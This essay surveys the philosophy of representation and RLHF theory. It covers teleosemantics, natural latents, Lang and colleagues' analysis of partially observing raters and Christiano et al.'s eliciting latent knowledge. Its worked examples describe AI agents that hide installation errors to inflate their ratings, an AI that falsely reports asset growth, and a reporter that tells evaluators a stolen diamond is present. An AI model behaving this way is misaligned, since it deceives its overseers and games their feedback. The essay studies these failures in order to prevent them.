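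Suppose a kangaroo rat can recognise a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and goes into the same internal state either way. As Garson explains the argument, the state is about the snake because that is what the two signs have in common. It can't be about the snake-shaped pattern on the rat's retina or about the rattle, since either one can produce the state without the other.

The standard objection is that the state might be about a disjunction of signs. Whenever a snake sets off the state, the rat has either a snake-shaped pattern on its retina or a rattling in its ears, so the state could mean just that. A third sense would only make the list longer. Dretske replied that some animals can learn new signs. If the rat comes to associate a smell with snakes, the smell will trigger the state too, so "snake" fits the state throughout the rat's life but no fixed list of signs does. A critic can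 answer that the list is still finite at any given moment. Garson thinks this misunderstands the rat's equipment, whose function is to respond to whatever signs the rat has learned, not to any particular list of them.

That is a good reply to anyone who proposes a list, but it works less well against someone who proposes "one of the signs I have learned". That description fits the rat's whole life without referring to anything beyond its senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers still disagree about whether learning solves the problem. If learning were necessary, animals could not represent distant things through inborn perception alone. Dretske himself seems to have dropped the general requirement by 1988.

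Peter Schulte (2018) relies on perceptual constancy. As a tennis ball flies towards you, its image on your retina grows, but the ball seems to stay the same size. Since many different retinal patterns produce the same perception, Schulte argues that the perception is about their common cause, in this case the ball's real size. Here too, the perception might instead be about a long disjunction of retinal patterns. Schulte therefore adds a rule that a perception is about its most natural normal cause, meaning the least disjunctive one. Garson objects that Schulte adds this rule only to get the right result, and that constancy is a special case of Dretske's many routes, limited to a single sense.

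Schulte's rule may well be the right way to describe a perception, but developers need more than a description. Suppose a reward model recognises grasps from a dozen camera angles. The rule favours describing its internal state as "the hand holds the ball", because that is much simpler than listing a dozen kinds of image. But if a hand that hovers without holding the ball produces the same state, it will get the same high score, whether we call that a mistake about grasping or a correct reading of the image. Extra cameras help because they make it harder to produce the signs without the grasp, which is one reason to build datasets with several measurements of the same outcome.

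### What the state is for

Other philosophers look for the answer in biological function. On the usual account, an organ's function is what earlier organs of its kind did that explains why animals still have it. Hearts make noise and pump blood, but animals still have them because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping is their function. Teleosemantics applies this idea to representation. An internal state is about worms if its function is to occur when there are worms, and it is mistaken if it occurs when there are none.

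Karen Neander held that a signal in the toad's brain is about worms because the toad's visual system has the function of producing it in response to worms. But the system responds to worms by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, so evolution favoured both responses. Neander's solution was that the pattern carries information about the worm but not the reverse, and that in such cases the signal is about the more distant of the two.

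In Schulte's counterexample, insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads have evolved to snap at red insects because they need potassium. Redness carries information about potassium, so under Neander's rule the toad's signal would be about potassium, although Neander wanted perception to be about visible features. Garson thinks this example belongs to the other dispute, about which property of the insect the toad represents. Either way, the rule explains why the signal is about the insect rather than the toad's retina, but it doesn't clearly determine how much further to trace the signal's causes.

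Ruth Millikan and David Papineau were the first to emphasize how an animal uses its signals. In Millikan's version, the frog's signal is about food because the frog's tongue has helped frogs survive by catching food, and it did so when the signal coincided with food. Neither a retinal pattern nor a disjunction of retinal patterns has nourished frogs, so this account can deal with the distality problem even for creatures that cannot learn.

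Critics say Millikan's theory can also give the wrong answer. Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. According to Millikan's theory, the brain state means something like "no snorf here", even though it responds to red and the kimu climb the hill to see red.

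If fake grasps sometimes fooled the evaluator, Millikan's reasoning suggests that the trained AI's internal state refers to the appearance of a grasp. Fake grasps then earned some of the reward that shaped the state, whereas fake flies never fed a frog. If the evaluator was never fooled, the theory doesn't settle whether the state refers to real grasps or to their appearance. One could reply that artefacts also get functions from their makers, who kept this system because they wanted it to grasp balls. That may be a fair way to assign functions, but which clips earned reward did not depend on the makers' intentions.

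The kimu also resemble the coin-collecting agent that learned to run to the right. Because coins earned the reward, a theory based on selection might imply that the agent's internal states were about the coin. But predicting what the agent will do when the coin is somewhere else requires knowing that it runs to the right.

### Do language models refer to anything outside text?

Language models learn mainly from text, which raises a more basic doubt about whether anything inside them refers to the world at all. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) starts from Stevan Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every word is defined only by other Chinese words. A language model turns words into vectors (lists of numbers), but these also seem to relate only to one another.

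They argue that a model can escape this by meeting two conditions that teleosemantics sets for animals. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have favoured the state because it carried that information. For the first condition, they point out that the people who wrote the training text had lived in the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts still refer to it. For the second, they appeal mainly to the later stage of training, which uses people's preferences between answers. If judges rank answers by truthfulness, training will favour internal states that help the model get the facts right.

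More tentatively, they argue that learning to predict text can sometimes be enough. Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in records of the board game Othello, and it developed an internal representation of the board. When Nanda and colleagues altered that representation so that a square holding the opponent's piece counted as holding the player's own, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

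This makes a fair case that some states inside language models are about more than text. It does not settle whether they are about outcomes or about an evaluator's observations, because a judge's impression of an answer is also outside the text, and judges who try to rank answers by truthfulness reward the ones they believe. In a footnote, Coelho Mollo and Millière dismiss traditional worries about exactly what a representation refers to, because they think theories of representation should be judged as scientific explanations. That may be reasonable if the question is whether a state has any content, but whether a state refers to the facts or to the judges' beliefs is a question about exactly what it refers to.

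A thought experiment by Coelho Mollo and Millière suggests another reason why developers cannot rely on this theory alone. An untrained network could, by coincidence, have exactly the same parameters as a trained model. They accept that its internal states would not yet refer to anything, because it has no history of training. But it would give the same answers as the trained model, and if it controlled a robot, it would make the same movements. To predict what a network will do, developers have to find out how its internal states respond to the world now, and its training history is only evidence of that.

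Other philosophers set stricter standards for meaning. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions and that language models lack the right ones. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, holds that organisms achieve grounding through experience of a world that matters to them, and concludes that the grounding problem remains unsolved. Even if these critics are right, a reward model's scores can depend on real grasps or on apparent ones, and developers would still want to know which.

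In a 2026 post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that a model may track whatever helps it with prediction, reward or control, and that its concepts may not match human ones at all. They also note that a model which receives images still needs the right training to represent anything more than patterns of pixels. They are more interested in recent robot models, where training favours internal states that help the robot bring about results in the world. But if a camera decides whether the robot has succeeded, it is again unclear whether those states refer to the result or to what the camera records.

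### Concepts that any good model would contain

If an AI's concepts could be alien, it would help to know which human concepts must have a counterpart in any good model of the world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a theorem about this that bears directly on the pointers problem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, meaning that its value could be worked out from the value of his.

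An earlier post, *Natural Latents: The Concepts*, has an example that makes the answer easier to see. Alice draws random green and purple lines. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines and sends the rest to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Call the finished pictures X₁ and X₂. The green lines, Λ, are a natural latent because they satisfy two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

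Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Mediation means that once you know the green lines, you can learn nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's. Redundancy means that you can work out the green lines from either picture alone, using some function f₁ or f₂. All the lines in Alice's picture together would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, because Bob's picture doesn't show her purple lines. If you took only one of the several green lines, mediation would fail because the pictures also share the others, though redundancy would still hold.

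Outside such simple examples, the conditions usually hold only approximately. Suppose you flip a coin in two batches of 1,000, without knowing its bias (its probability of landing heads). Given the bias, the batches are independent, so mediation holds exactly. Either batch alone lets you estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so redundancy nearly holds if you round the bias coarsely enough.

Wentworth and Lorell do the calculation for a simpler quantity, whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. They measure uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. If every bias is initially equally likely, someone who sees only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. Most of this comes from coins that are almost fair. Their theorem implies that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits.

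In general, any variable that satisfies mediation determines any variable that satisfies redundancy. This is because the mediating variable must contain everything the two observables have in common, including anything you can read off each one separately. So if Alice's variable is a natural latent, and Bob's fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, then hers is a function of his. Only natural latents come with this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's variable must be something he could work out from either one.

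This limits how much the theorem helps us tell outcomes from appearances. It covers a Bob who has no concept beyond the raw record X₁, but only because the record already reveals what Alice cares about. The guarantee weakens when the record can mislead, because there is then less redundancy.

Rare deceptions are a particular problem because the theorem is about averages. In the donor's village, let X₁ be the inspector's report and X₂ a laboratory test that is almost always right. Suppose bribes make one good report in 1,000 false, and bad reports are always true. A good report then leaves only about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the water, so "clean water" is still very nearly a natural latent. But Bob's nearest equivalent could be "good report", which differs from "clean water" in exactly the bribed cases. If an AI learns to pay bribes, those cases will become common, and we will be able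 to infer little about the new cases from an average over the old ones.

Even when a natural latent is perfect, agents who want to communicate must find out which words refer to which latents, as Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge. The theorem also doesn't cover what Bob wants, so he could represent clean water perfectly and still aim for good reports.

### Values that may not qualify

Wentworth and Lorell give some reason to expect concepts to match in practice. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and different neural networks seem to converge on similar internal representations. Their standard example of a natural latent is the temperature of a gas in a container, which you can measure from any reasonably large part of the gas. But natural latents do not always exist, and many things people value are harder to infer from their parts.

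Other people's feelings may fail the redundancy condition, since someone can smile while miserable. In Nozick's story of the deceived man, nothing he sees reveals whether his family loves him. Other observables might reveal it, such as what his wife tells each of two close friends. So whether love is a natural latent depends on which parts of the world the two agents are predicting. If nobody ever observes any trace of an outcome, as with the name on a plaque launched into space, no choice of observations will reveal it.

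Depression may fail the mediation condition. If poor sleep and low mood make each other worse, knowing that someone is depressed does not make their sleep and mood statistically independent. A detailed description of all their problems might, but you could not infer it from their mood alone.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) does not settle such cases. It lists concepts for its author to work through later, from balls and dogs to monogamy and consciousness, but contains no experiments or proofs. It also observes that Wentworth and Lorell very rarely discuss anything like friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness.

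Commenters on the post suggested other hard cases. One doubted that "chair" is a natural concept, because what chairs share is that one person can sit on them. Another asked whether honesty would make sense to a superintelligent AI. People who put down ant traps deceive the ants, but we would hardly call them dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ants as agents we communicate with. According to another comment, calling someone honest also implies that their behaviour is good. If so, two people could agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was honest, and no record of what happened would determine the answer.

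*Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, a follow-up by the same author, adds that latents belong to a particular environment, and that language models have mostly observed text rather than the physical world. The theorem applies only to things that both agents predict in the same way. For a language model and a person, these may be descriptions of grasped balls rather than the balls. If the descriptions are nearly always true, a model that explains what they have in common will represent something close to the fact that the hand holds the ball, but if people often describe grasps that never happened, the model may represent only what people tend to write.

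## What does a reward model learn when raters see only part of what happened?

Training uses raters' comparisons to determine which of a reward model's concepts earn a high score. When raters see everything and choose according to the standard formula, unlimited comparisons determine the return G up to an added constant. Lang and colleagues keep the formula but let the rater see only part of what happened, while the policy still sees everything. The rater's values are stable and concern the world itself.

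### What the comparisons now measure

The observation function O maps each sequence of world states s to what the rater sees, O(s). If the AI is a coding assistant, s includes every command it ran and every file it changed, while O(s) may be a log of a few lines. Several sequences can produce the same log, so the rater has to guess which one happened. Her belief B(s′ | o) is the probability she assigns to sequence s′ after seeing o. She values o at the average return over all sequences, weighted by these probabilities. Her beliefs need not be accurate or even reasonable, as long as the probabilities for each observation add up to 1.

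Developers who run ordinary RLHF ignore all this and treat each choice as a verdict on s itself. The calculation that recovers G from a fully informed rater's choices then gives them something else, again up to a constant:

G_obs(s) = Σₛ′ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′)

The observation return, G_obs, is the value the rater expects given what they saw. Suppose a grasp is worth 1 and a miss 0, and a video leaves the rater 90% sure that the hand grasped the object. G_obs is then 0.9, whether the hand grasped the object or only hovered near it.

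The policy then learns to maximise its average G_obs, written J_obs, although the rater would want it to maximise its average true return, J. Raising J requires making good things happen, but the policy can raise J_obs by making the rater believe they happened. Often the easiest way to do that is to make them happen, though training favours an easier way if there is one. Lang and colleagues point out that the same applies to direct preference optimization, an alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

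### Looking better than the best policy

A rater overestimates a sequence if its G_obs is higher than its G, and underestimates it if G_obs is lower. A policy's overestimation error, Ē⁺, is the amount of overestimation averaged over everything the policy does, and its underestimation error, Ē⁻, is the same average for underestimation. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways a policy π can go wrong compared with a reference policy, normally the one with the highest J.

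Deceptive inflation means that π has both a higher overestimation error and a higher J_obs than the reference policy. The rater thinks π performs better than the reference policy, but she also overestimates it more. "Deceptive" here follows a definition of deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, which a policy can do without any intention to deceive and without representing the rater at all.

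Overjustification means that π has a lower underestimation error than the reference policy but also a lower J. The rater has a more accurate picture of what the policy did, but the policy sacrificed too much performance to give it to her. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work. The supervisor is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

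The main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that a given world state always produces the same observation, that comparisons are unlimited, and that the reward model is flexible enough to represent G_obs, which may not break down into rewards for individual states. Under these assumptions, RLHF favours a policy that is optimal for J_obs. If that policy is not optimal for J, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with a policy that is optimal for J but not for J_obs.

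The proof is short. A rater cannot both overestimate and underestimate the same sequence, so for each sequence the overestimation minus the underestimation is simply G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's behaviour gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The policy that RLHF favours has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so J_obs − J is larger for it. This difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the favoured policy must have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Since its J_obs is higher and its J is lower, an increase in overestimation counts as deceptive inflation and a decrease in underestimation counts as overjustification.

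This argument does not require either policy to be optimal. Whenever one policy looks better than another but is worse, at least one of the two errors has moved in the direction described. The theorem is therefore close to an accounting identity, and it does not predict how often training will produce such a policy or how bad it will be. It shows that a policy can go wrong in this way without any increase in false beliefs, so someone looking only for deception could miss the problem. Conversely, a policy can be overestimated and still be the best one available, as the policy that RLHF favours is in another of the paper's examples.

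### An agent that can hide its errors

In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer and the rater reads the log. The agent first installs the drivers for a graphics card, which is worth 1 point. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on the card. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can install CUDA normally, install it with an added instruction that discards any error messages, or skip it. The instruction doesn't affect whether the installation works, but the rater dislikes hidden failures and takes off a further r points for each one.

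A successful installation appears in the log either way, and an open failure appears as an error. After a hidden failure, the log contains only the message about the drivers, which is also all it contains if the agent skipped CUDA. Let p_H be the rater's suspicion, the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log. Skipping has a true return of 1 and a hidden failure has a true return of −4 − r, so she values the log at

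(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H(5 + r)

Suppose the installation works half the time and r is 1. Installing openly gives 11 or −4, an average of 3.5. The log always shows the outcome, so the rater also values this option at 3.5 on average. Hiding errors gives 11 or −5, an average of 3, but the rater values a hidden failure at 1 − 6p_H and so values hiding at 6 − 3p_H on average. Skipping is worth 1, but the rater values it at 1 − 6p_H.

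| What the agent does about CUDA | True return | Apparent return at 50% suspicion | Apparent return at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs it openly | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs it and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Skips it | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

At 50% suspicion, training favours hiding errors, a policy the rater overestimates by 1.5 points on average. This is deceptive inflation, because she never overestimates an open installation. At 90% suspicion, training favours installing openly. The switch happens at about 83% suspicion, where 6 − 3p_H equals 3.5.

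In general, the agent no longer gains by hiding a failure once p_H is above 5/(5 + r). The formula doesn't include the chance of success because hiding matters only when the installation fails. The agent then leaves either an error message, which the rater values at −4, or an ambiguous log. If she objects strongly to hidden failures (r = 20), a suspicion of just over 20% is enough to deter the agent. If she objects only mildly, then to deter it she must think that most ambiguous logs conceal a failure.

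Making raters more suspicious can lead to overjustification. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time. Skipping it is then the best option, with a return of 1, compared with −2.5 for an open attempt and −3.4 for a hidden one. To a rater with 90% suspicion, skipping looks like −4.4, a hidden attempt like −2.9 and an open attempt like −2.5, so training favours the open attempt. The agent tries an installation that will probably fail, and scores 3.5 points less on average than if it had skipped it, because an honest decision to skip would look like a cover-up.

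Making the rater more trusting doesn't help either. At 50% suspicion, a hidden attempt appears to the rater to be worth −0.7 and skipping −2. A hidden attempt looks better than skipping at any level of suspicion, because it produces either the same log or a visible success, so ordinary RLHF would never lead to the best policy here.

A companion example reverses what appears in the log. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log shows an error if the NumPy installation fails and nothing if it succeeds. The agent can also turn on verbose logging, which shows that the installation worked but fills the log with detail the rater doesn't want. Compared with skipping NumPy, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. If the installation works half the time, quiet installation is the best policy, averaging 2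 points.

Training never favours trying to install NumPy quietly, however much the rater trusts the agent, because that leaves an error in the log half the time, while skipping NumPy always leaves a silent log. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means success values a silent log at 4.5, so training favours skipping the installation. A rater who is only 10% sure values it at 0.5, so training favours verbose logging, which looks like 1.5. Training switches from favouring verbose logging to favouring skipping once the rater is more than 30% sure that silence means success.

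Lang and colleagues checked these break-even points by training reward models on the choices of a simulated rater. The CUDA results matched the algebra exactly, and the NumPy results matched it in all but four settings. This confirms the calculations, but only experiments with real raters can show how suspicious people are of a short log.

### What developers could learn if they knew the rater's beliefs

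Part of the trouble is that ordinary RLHF treats the rater as having seen everything. Suppose that developers knew exactly what she believes on seeing each log. They could then look for a return function whose average under her beliefs explains her choices, instead of one that explains them directly. Theorem 5.2 describes how much they could find out. Even with unlimited comparisons, a return function G̃ fits her choices perfectly whenever

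G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless. B is the matrix of the rater's beliefs, with a row for each observation and a column for each sequence of states. Multiplying it by a return function gives the value she puts on each observation. The kernel of B, ker B, contains every change to the returns that leaves those values the same. Γ adds up the rewards of individual states to give returns, and its image, im Γ, contains every return function that can be built this way. Lang and colleagues call the overlap of ker B and im Γ the ambiguity. It contains every way her return function could have been different without changing any of her choices.

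When two sequences look the same to raters, we can raise the value of one and lower the value of the other so that their weighted average stays the same, so ker B always contains such changes. Knowing that returns are sums of rewards can sometimes rule these changes out.

The NumPy example shows how other logs can resolve an ambiguous one. A silent log may mean a quiet success or a skipped installation, and the value the rater gives it is only the average of those two outcomes' values, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. However, developers can work out the value of skipping NumPy from logs that leave no doubt about what happened. They add the value of installing Python and then failing to install NumPy to the value of doing nothing, then subtract the value of failing to install NumPy without Python. The other rewards cancel, leaving the value of installing Python and stopping. If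 the rater values the silent log at 4.5 points more than this, and developers know she is 90% sure that silence means success, then a quiet success must be worth 4.5/0.9, or 5, points more than skipping. Developers can therefore recover the value of each outcome, even though the rater still can't tell which one produced a silent log.

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation produces no error messages, so the log is the same whether or not the agent switched them off. Both kinds of success are worth 10 points. If the rater thinks they are equally likely, she would make the same choices if an open success were worth 0 and a success with errors switched off were worth 20, because the average would still be 10. Developers who inferred values of 0 and 20 would train the agent to hide its errors, even though they had modelled the rater perfectly. They could not use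 any other log to separate the two values.

Lang and colleagues tested this approach in four settings, which they chose so that ordinary RLHF would fail. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the best policy in three of them.

| Setting | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA works 50% of the time, suspicion 50% | Install openly | Hide errors | Hide errors |
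| CUDA works 10% of the time, suspicion 90% | Skip | Install openly | Skip |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, trust in silence 90% | Install quietly | Skip | Install quietly |
| NumPy works 50% of the time, trust in silence 10% | Install quietly | Install with verbose logging | Install quietly |

The theorem predicts only the two NumPy successes. The ambiguity remains in both CUDA settings, and Lang and colleagues attribute the success in one of them to luck. Since all ten training runs gave the same result, the luck presumably lay in which of the many compatible return functions this training method tends to find. The experimental conditions were also as favourable as possible, since the rater was simulated and the learning system had access to its beliefs and exact choice probabilities.

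Modelling the rater's beliefs can even make things worse. For example, two of three options might look the same to her and be equally bad, while the third looks different and is better. Ordinary RLHF correctly prefers the third, because the rater's average for the two bad options equals the true value of each. A method that models her beliefs may instead learn a return function that gives one bad option a very high value and the other a very low one. That function would fit her choices equally well, but a policy trained on it would choose a bad option. Developers would therefore also need a way to choose cautiously among the return functions that fit.

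Developers would not need to know the rater's beliefs perfectly. Where no ambiguity remains, Theorem 5.4 guarantees that sufficiently small errors about her beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. How much error is tolerable depends on the case. If the NumPy rater is 90% sure that silence means success and developers assume 85%, they will infer that a quiet success is worth 5.3 points more than skipping, instead of the true 5. If she is 10% sure and they assume 5%, they will infer a difference of 10 points.

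### Beliefs about features

All this requires the rater to have a probability for every possible history of the computer, given every possible log, and nobody has such detailed beliefs. Someone reading a log thinks about whether the installation worked or the code is safe. Lang and Forré therefore replace beliefs about whole histories with beliefs about features like these, and the rater weights each feature by how much she likes it.

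A human belief model specifies which features matter, how much of each a behaviour actually contains, and how much of each the rater believes is present in what she sees. It can also include known limits on what she might like. Developers use her ratings to infer how much she likes each feature. The model is complete if it and the ratings together determine the true value of every possible behaviour.

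In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. The first has rule-breaking and a moral lesson, the second has non-linear storytelling and a moral lesson, and the third is scary and has a moral lesson. The fourth has non-linear storytelling of strength 3 and a moral lesson of strength 2. Alice rates them −3, 1, 0 and 4. The only preferences that fit these ratings are −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear storytelling, 1 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons, so four ratings are enough to predict her opinion of any story. If developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, they don't need her rating of the scary story.

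Completeness holds if the true features of every possible behaviour can be obtained by adding and subtracting the combinations of features the rater has believed she saw (Theorem 2.11). To meet this condition, she must sometimes believe that a problem has occurred if that problem can occur. Suppose a rater judges computer programs and never notices a security vulnerability. Her ratings would be the same whether she hated vulnerabilities, liked them or didn't care about them, so a reward model fitted to the ratings could end up rewarding them.

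Lang and Forré show that one more program can solve this. Suppose the rater values valid code at 3 points and a vulnerability at −10. She gives 3 to a program whose vulnerability she missed, and −7 to a similar program whose vulnerability she noticed. If developers know that she missed the vulnerability in the first program and saw it in the second, they can attribute the 10-point difference to the vulnerability and correct the first program's value to −7, without her having to become a better judge. But if they knew that much about every program, they might hardly need her ratings.

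Developers also rarely know which features a rater has in mind. Lang and Forré prove that a substitute model can be used if it covers the true one, meaning that for any preferences the rater might have, some setting of the substitute gives the same true values and the same ratings. If the substitute is also complete, every setting that reproduces her ratings gives the correct true values, even if its features differ from hers (Theorem 3.2). However, a substitute that covers the true model has at least as much ambiguity, and may have more.

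The paper's example is a hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. The rater watches from below, so she can't see how far up anything is. She wants the hand to press the button and doesn't care how the scene is oriented. Developers know that only presses matter to her, but they treat every arrangement of hand and button as a separate feature. If they require rotated and mirrored arrangements to have equal rewards, their model covers hers and has no ambiguity. Without this requirement, the ambiguity returns, because a bonus for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its mirror image would cancel out in everything she sees.

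### A proposal to build belief models from foundation models

Lang and Forré suggest that a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind chatbots, could supply the features. One copy, the full-view copy, would read the full record of what an AI did, and its internal activations would represent the features that were really present. A second, the rater-view copy, would read only what the rater saw. Developers would adapt it to share her blind spots, so that its activations represented what she believed. They would then train a probe, here a weighted sum of activations, to predict her ratings from the rater-view copy. Applying the same weights to the full-view copy would give a score for what really happened.

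A capable model may well have features for whatever the rater has in mind, since researchers have found that weighted sums of a model's activations often correspond to concepts people recognise. The bigger difficulty is the rater-view copy, which Lang and Forré also regard as the weakest part of the proposal. If the rater praises a program without noticing its vulnerability, but the rater-view copy detects it, the probe will learn that vulnerabilities are acceptable and carry this mistake over to the full-view copy.

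Developers might avoid this by prompting the copy to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a less capable version from earlier in its training. Neither is certain to work. A model that imitates a person's answers may still represent the truth internally, and Lang and Forré cite research in which probes could detect whether a statement was true even when the model's output was false. A less capable model may also have different blind spots than a person.

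The proposal is simplest when the rater lacks only information. One foundation model can then fill both roles without any imitation. The only change from ordinary RLHF is that the reward model sees just the rater's logs while it learns to predict the ratings. Afterwards, it receives the full record. In the CUDA example, it could learn from visible failures that raters dislike failed installations, and might then recognise one in the full record of an agent that had discarded the error message. But it might instead learn only to look for error messages. Lang and Forré present the idea as preliminary and did not test it.

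### How much depends on the assumptions

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for the rater's choices does not describe people accurately. They consider it an optimistic assumption and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad. That expectation is reasonable for their negative results, and they support it with an example that does not use the formula. The example has three possible outcomes, A, B and C, and the rater cannot tell A from B. B is better than A, but aiming for it is slightly risky because the attempt sometimes ends in C. However the rater makes her choices, they cannot distinguish A from B, so the reward model scores the two equally. If it scores them above C, the policy aims for A, which is safer than aiming for B, and if it scores them below C, the policy aims for C. In both cases the policy does not aim for B, which is the best option.

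The more hopeful results depend much more on the formula, because developers have to infer differences in value from how often people choose each option. Suppose people answer more erratically when a comparison involves an ambiguous log, so that β, which measures their consistency, falls from 1 to 0.5. They would then pick an option that is better by 2 points 73% of the time instead of 88%, and developers who assumed that β was always 1 would infer a difference of only 1 point. People may also mark down an ambiguous log because they dislike uncertainty, which would make their ratings look like those of a more suspicious rater. The feature-based version avoids inferring values from choices by using exact numerical ratings, but these are harder for people to give. It also assumes that the value of a behaviour is a simple sum, although a vulnerability may matter a lot in a banking program and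 very little in a classroom exercise.

The assumption of fixed beliefs probably makes the negative results too pessimistic. In the CUDA example, the rater's suspicion stays the same however often the agent hides its errors. Lang and colleagues prove that if she always knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs would equal J, however little she saw. She would know that an agent that always attempts the installation and hides its errors produces a short log only when the installation fails. Her suspicion would then be 100%, and she would value hiding errors at 3 points, its true value. Real raters are somewhere in between. They may become more suspicious after somebody discovers a hidden failure, but they cannot learn from the logs alone how often failures are hidden. Such changes also make raters' beliefs harder for developers to know, since they will differ between people and over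 time.

In another respect, the model understates how much an AI can influence the rater's beliefs. It assumes that what the rater sees depends only on the state of the world, so Lang and colleagues leave out AI systems that describe their own work. They mention an AI that manages somebody's assets and falsely assures them that the assets are growing. An agent that writes its own summary can influence the rater more than one that can only discard error messages.

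Developers could avoid modelling raters' beliefs by paying for better observations, for instance by combining many cheap judgements of logs with a few by people who inspect the whole computer. In the CUDA example, an inspector who could see which commands the agent ran could compare an open success with one where error messages were switched off, a comparison no log allows. Raters could also ask the AI what it did. Lang and colleagues note that this would require finding out what a model believes and translating it into human concepts. Developers would also need some assurance that the AI's answers reflected what it had represented as true rather than what the rater would have concluded from the log.

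## Is correct feedback enough to rule out a model that only predicts the evaluator?

Developers who ask an AI what it did can check some of its answers. Rewarding only the ones they know to be right might not teach the AI to keep saying what it represents as true when nobody can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it might learn something else.

### The guarded diamond

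"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a hypothetical vault that holds a diamond and is full of sensors and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. The AI's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge some of these predicted videos, a reward model learns from their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video scores well.

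A video usually shows a diamond because the diamond is there. But the search may find actions that let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or that put a picture of the room in front of the camera. People would see a diamond in the video and approve the plan. More cameras would make this harder, but an AI that can search through plans too complicated for people to follow might find a way around those too.

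The predictor can only predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft if it accounts for the picture in front of the lens, so it has information that the camera image lacks. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. If the reporter answered "no", people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

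The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with questions people can answer. A weak AI runs the vault, so people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is clumsy enough to notice. They label each video and train the reporter to match their labels, hoping it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI takes over.

### Two reporters with identical scores

To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net has a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag".

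One possible reporter, the direct translator, computes the person's variable from the predictor's variables, in this case by searching the points until it finds the diamond. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to compute what a person would conclude from them. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture in front of the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is still there.

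In the training videos, people always reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and score equally well. As with the robot hand, more labels of this kind cannot distinguish between them, and any label that people got wrong would favour the human simulator.

A human simulator doesn't need to want people's approval. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that such a model may reason to an answer much as a person would, because that is easier to learn than extracting the answer from the predictor. Developers could look for a motive to deceive them, correctly find none, and still have a reporter that describes a fake diamond as real.

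### Labels from people who know more

Christiano and colleagues treat the problem as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which the method would produce the wrong reporter. The situation can be unlikely as long as it is coherent, because the researchers want a method that works no matter how capable the AI becomes or how it thinks. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method could fail, but not how likely that is.

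One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer. A person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then labels the video. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while a viewer thinks of three others, checks them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this viewer would give wrong answers during training.

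*Split Personality Training* (2026) applies the same principle to language models. It trains a model to take on a second, honest persona. The training data come from an external model whose input includes both a biased and an unbiased set of instructions and identifies which set produced each response. A reviewer who saw only the response would lack this information, so the persona cannot do well just by predicting what that reviewer would write.

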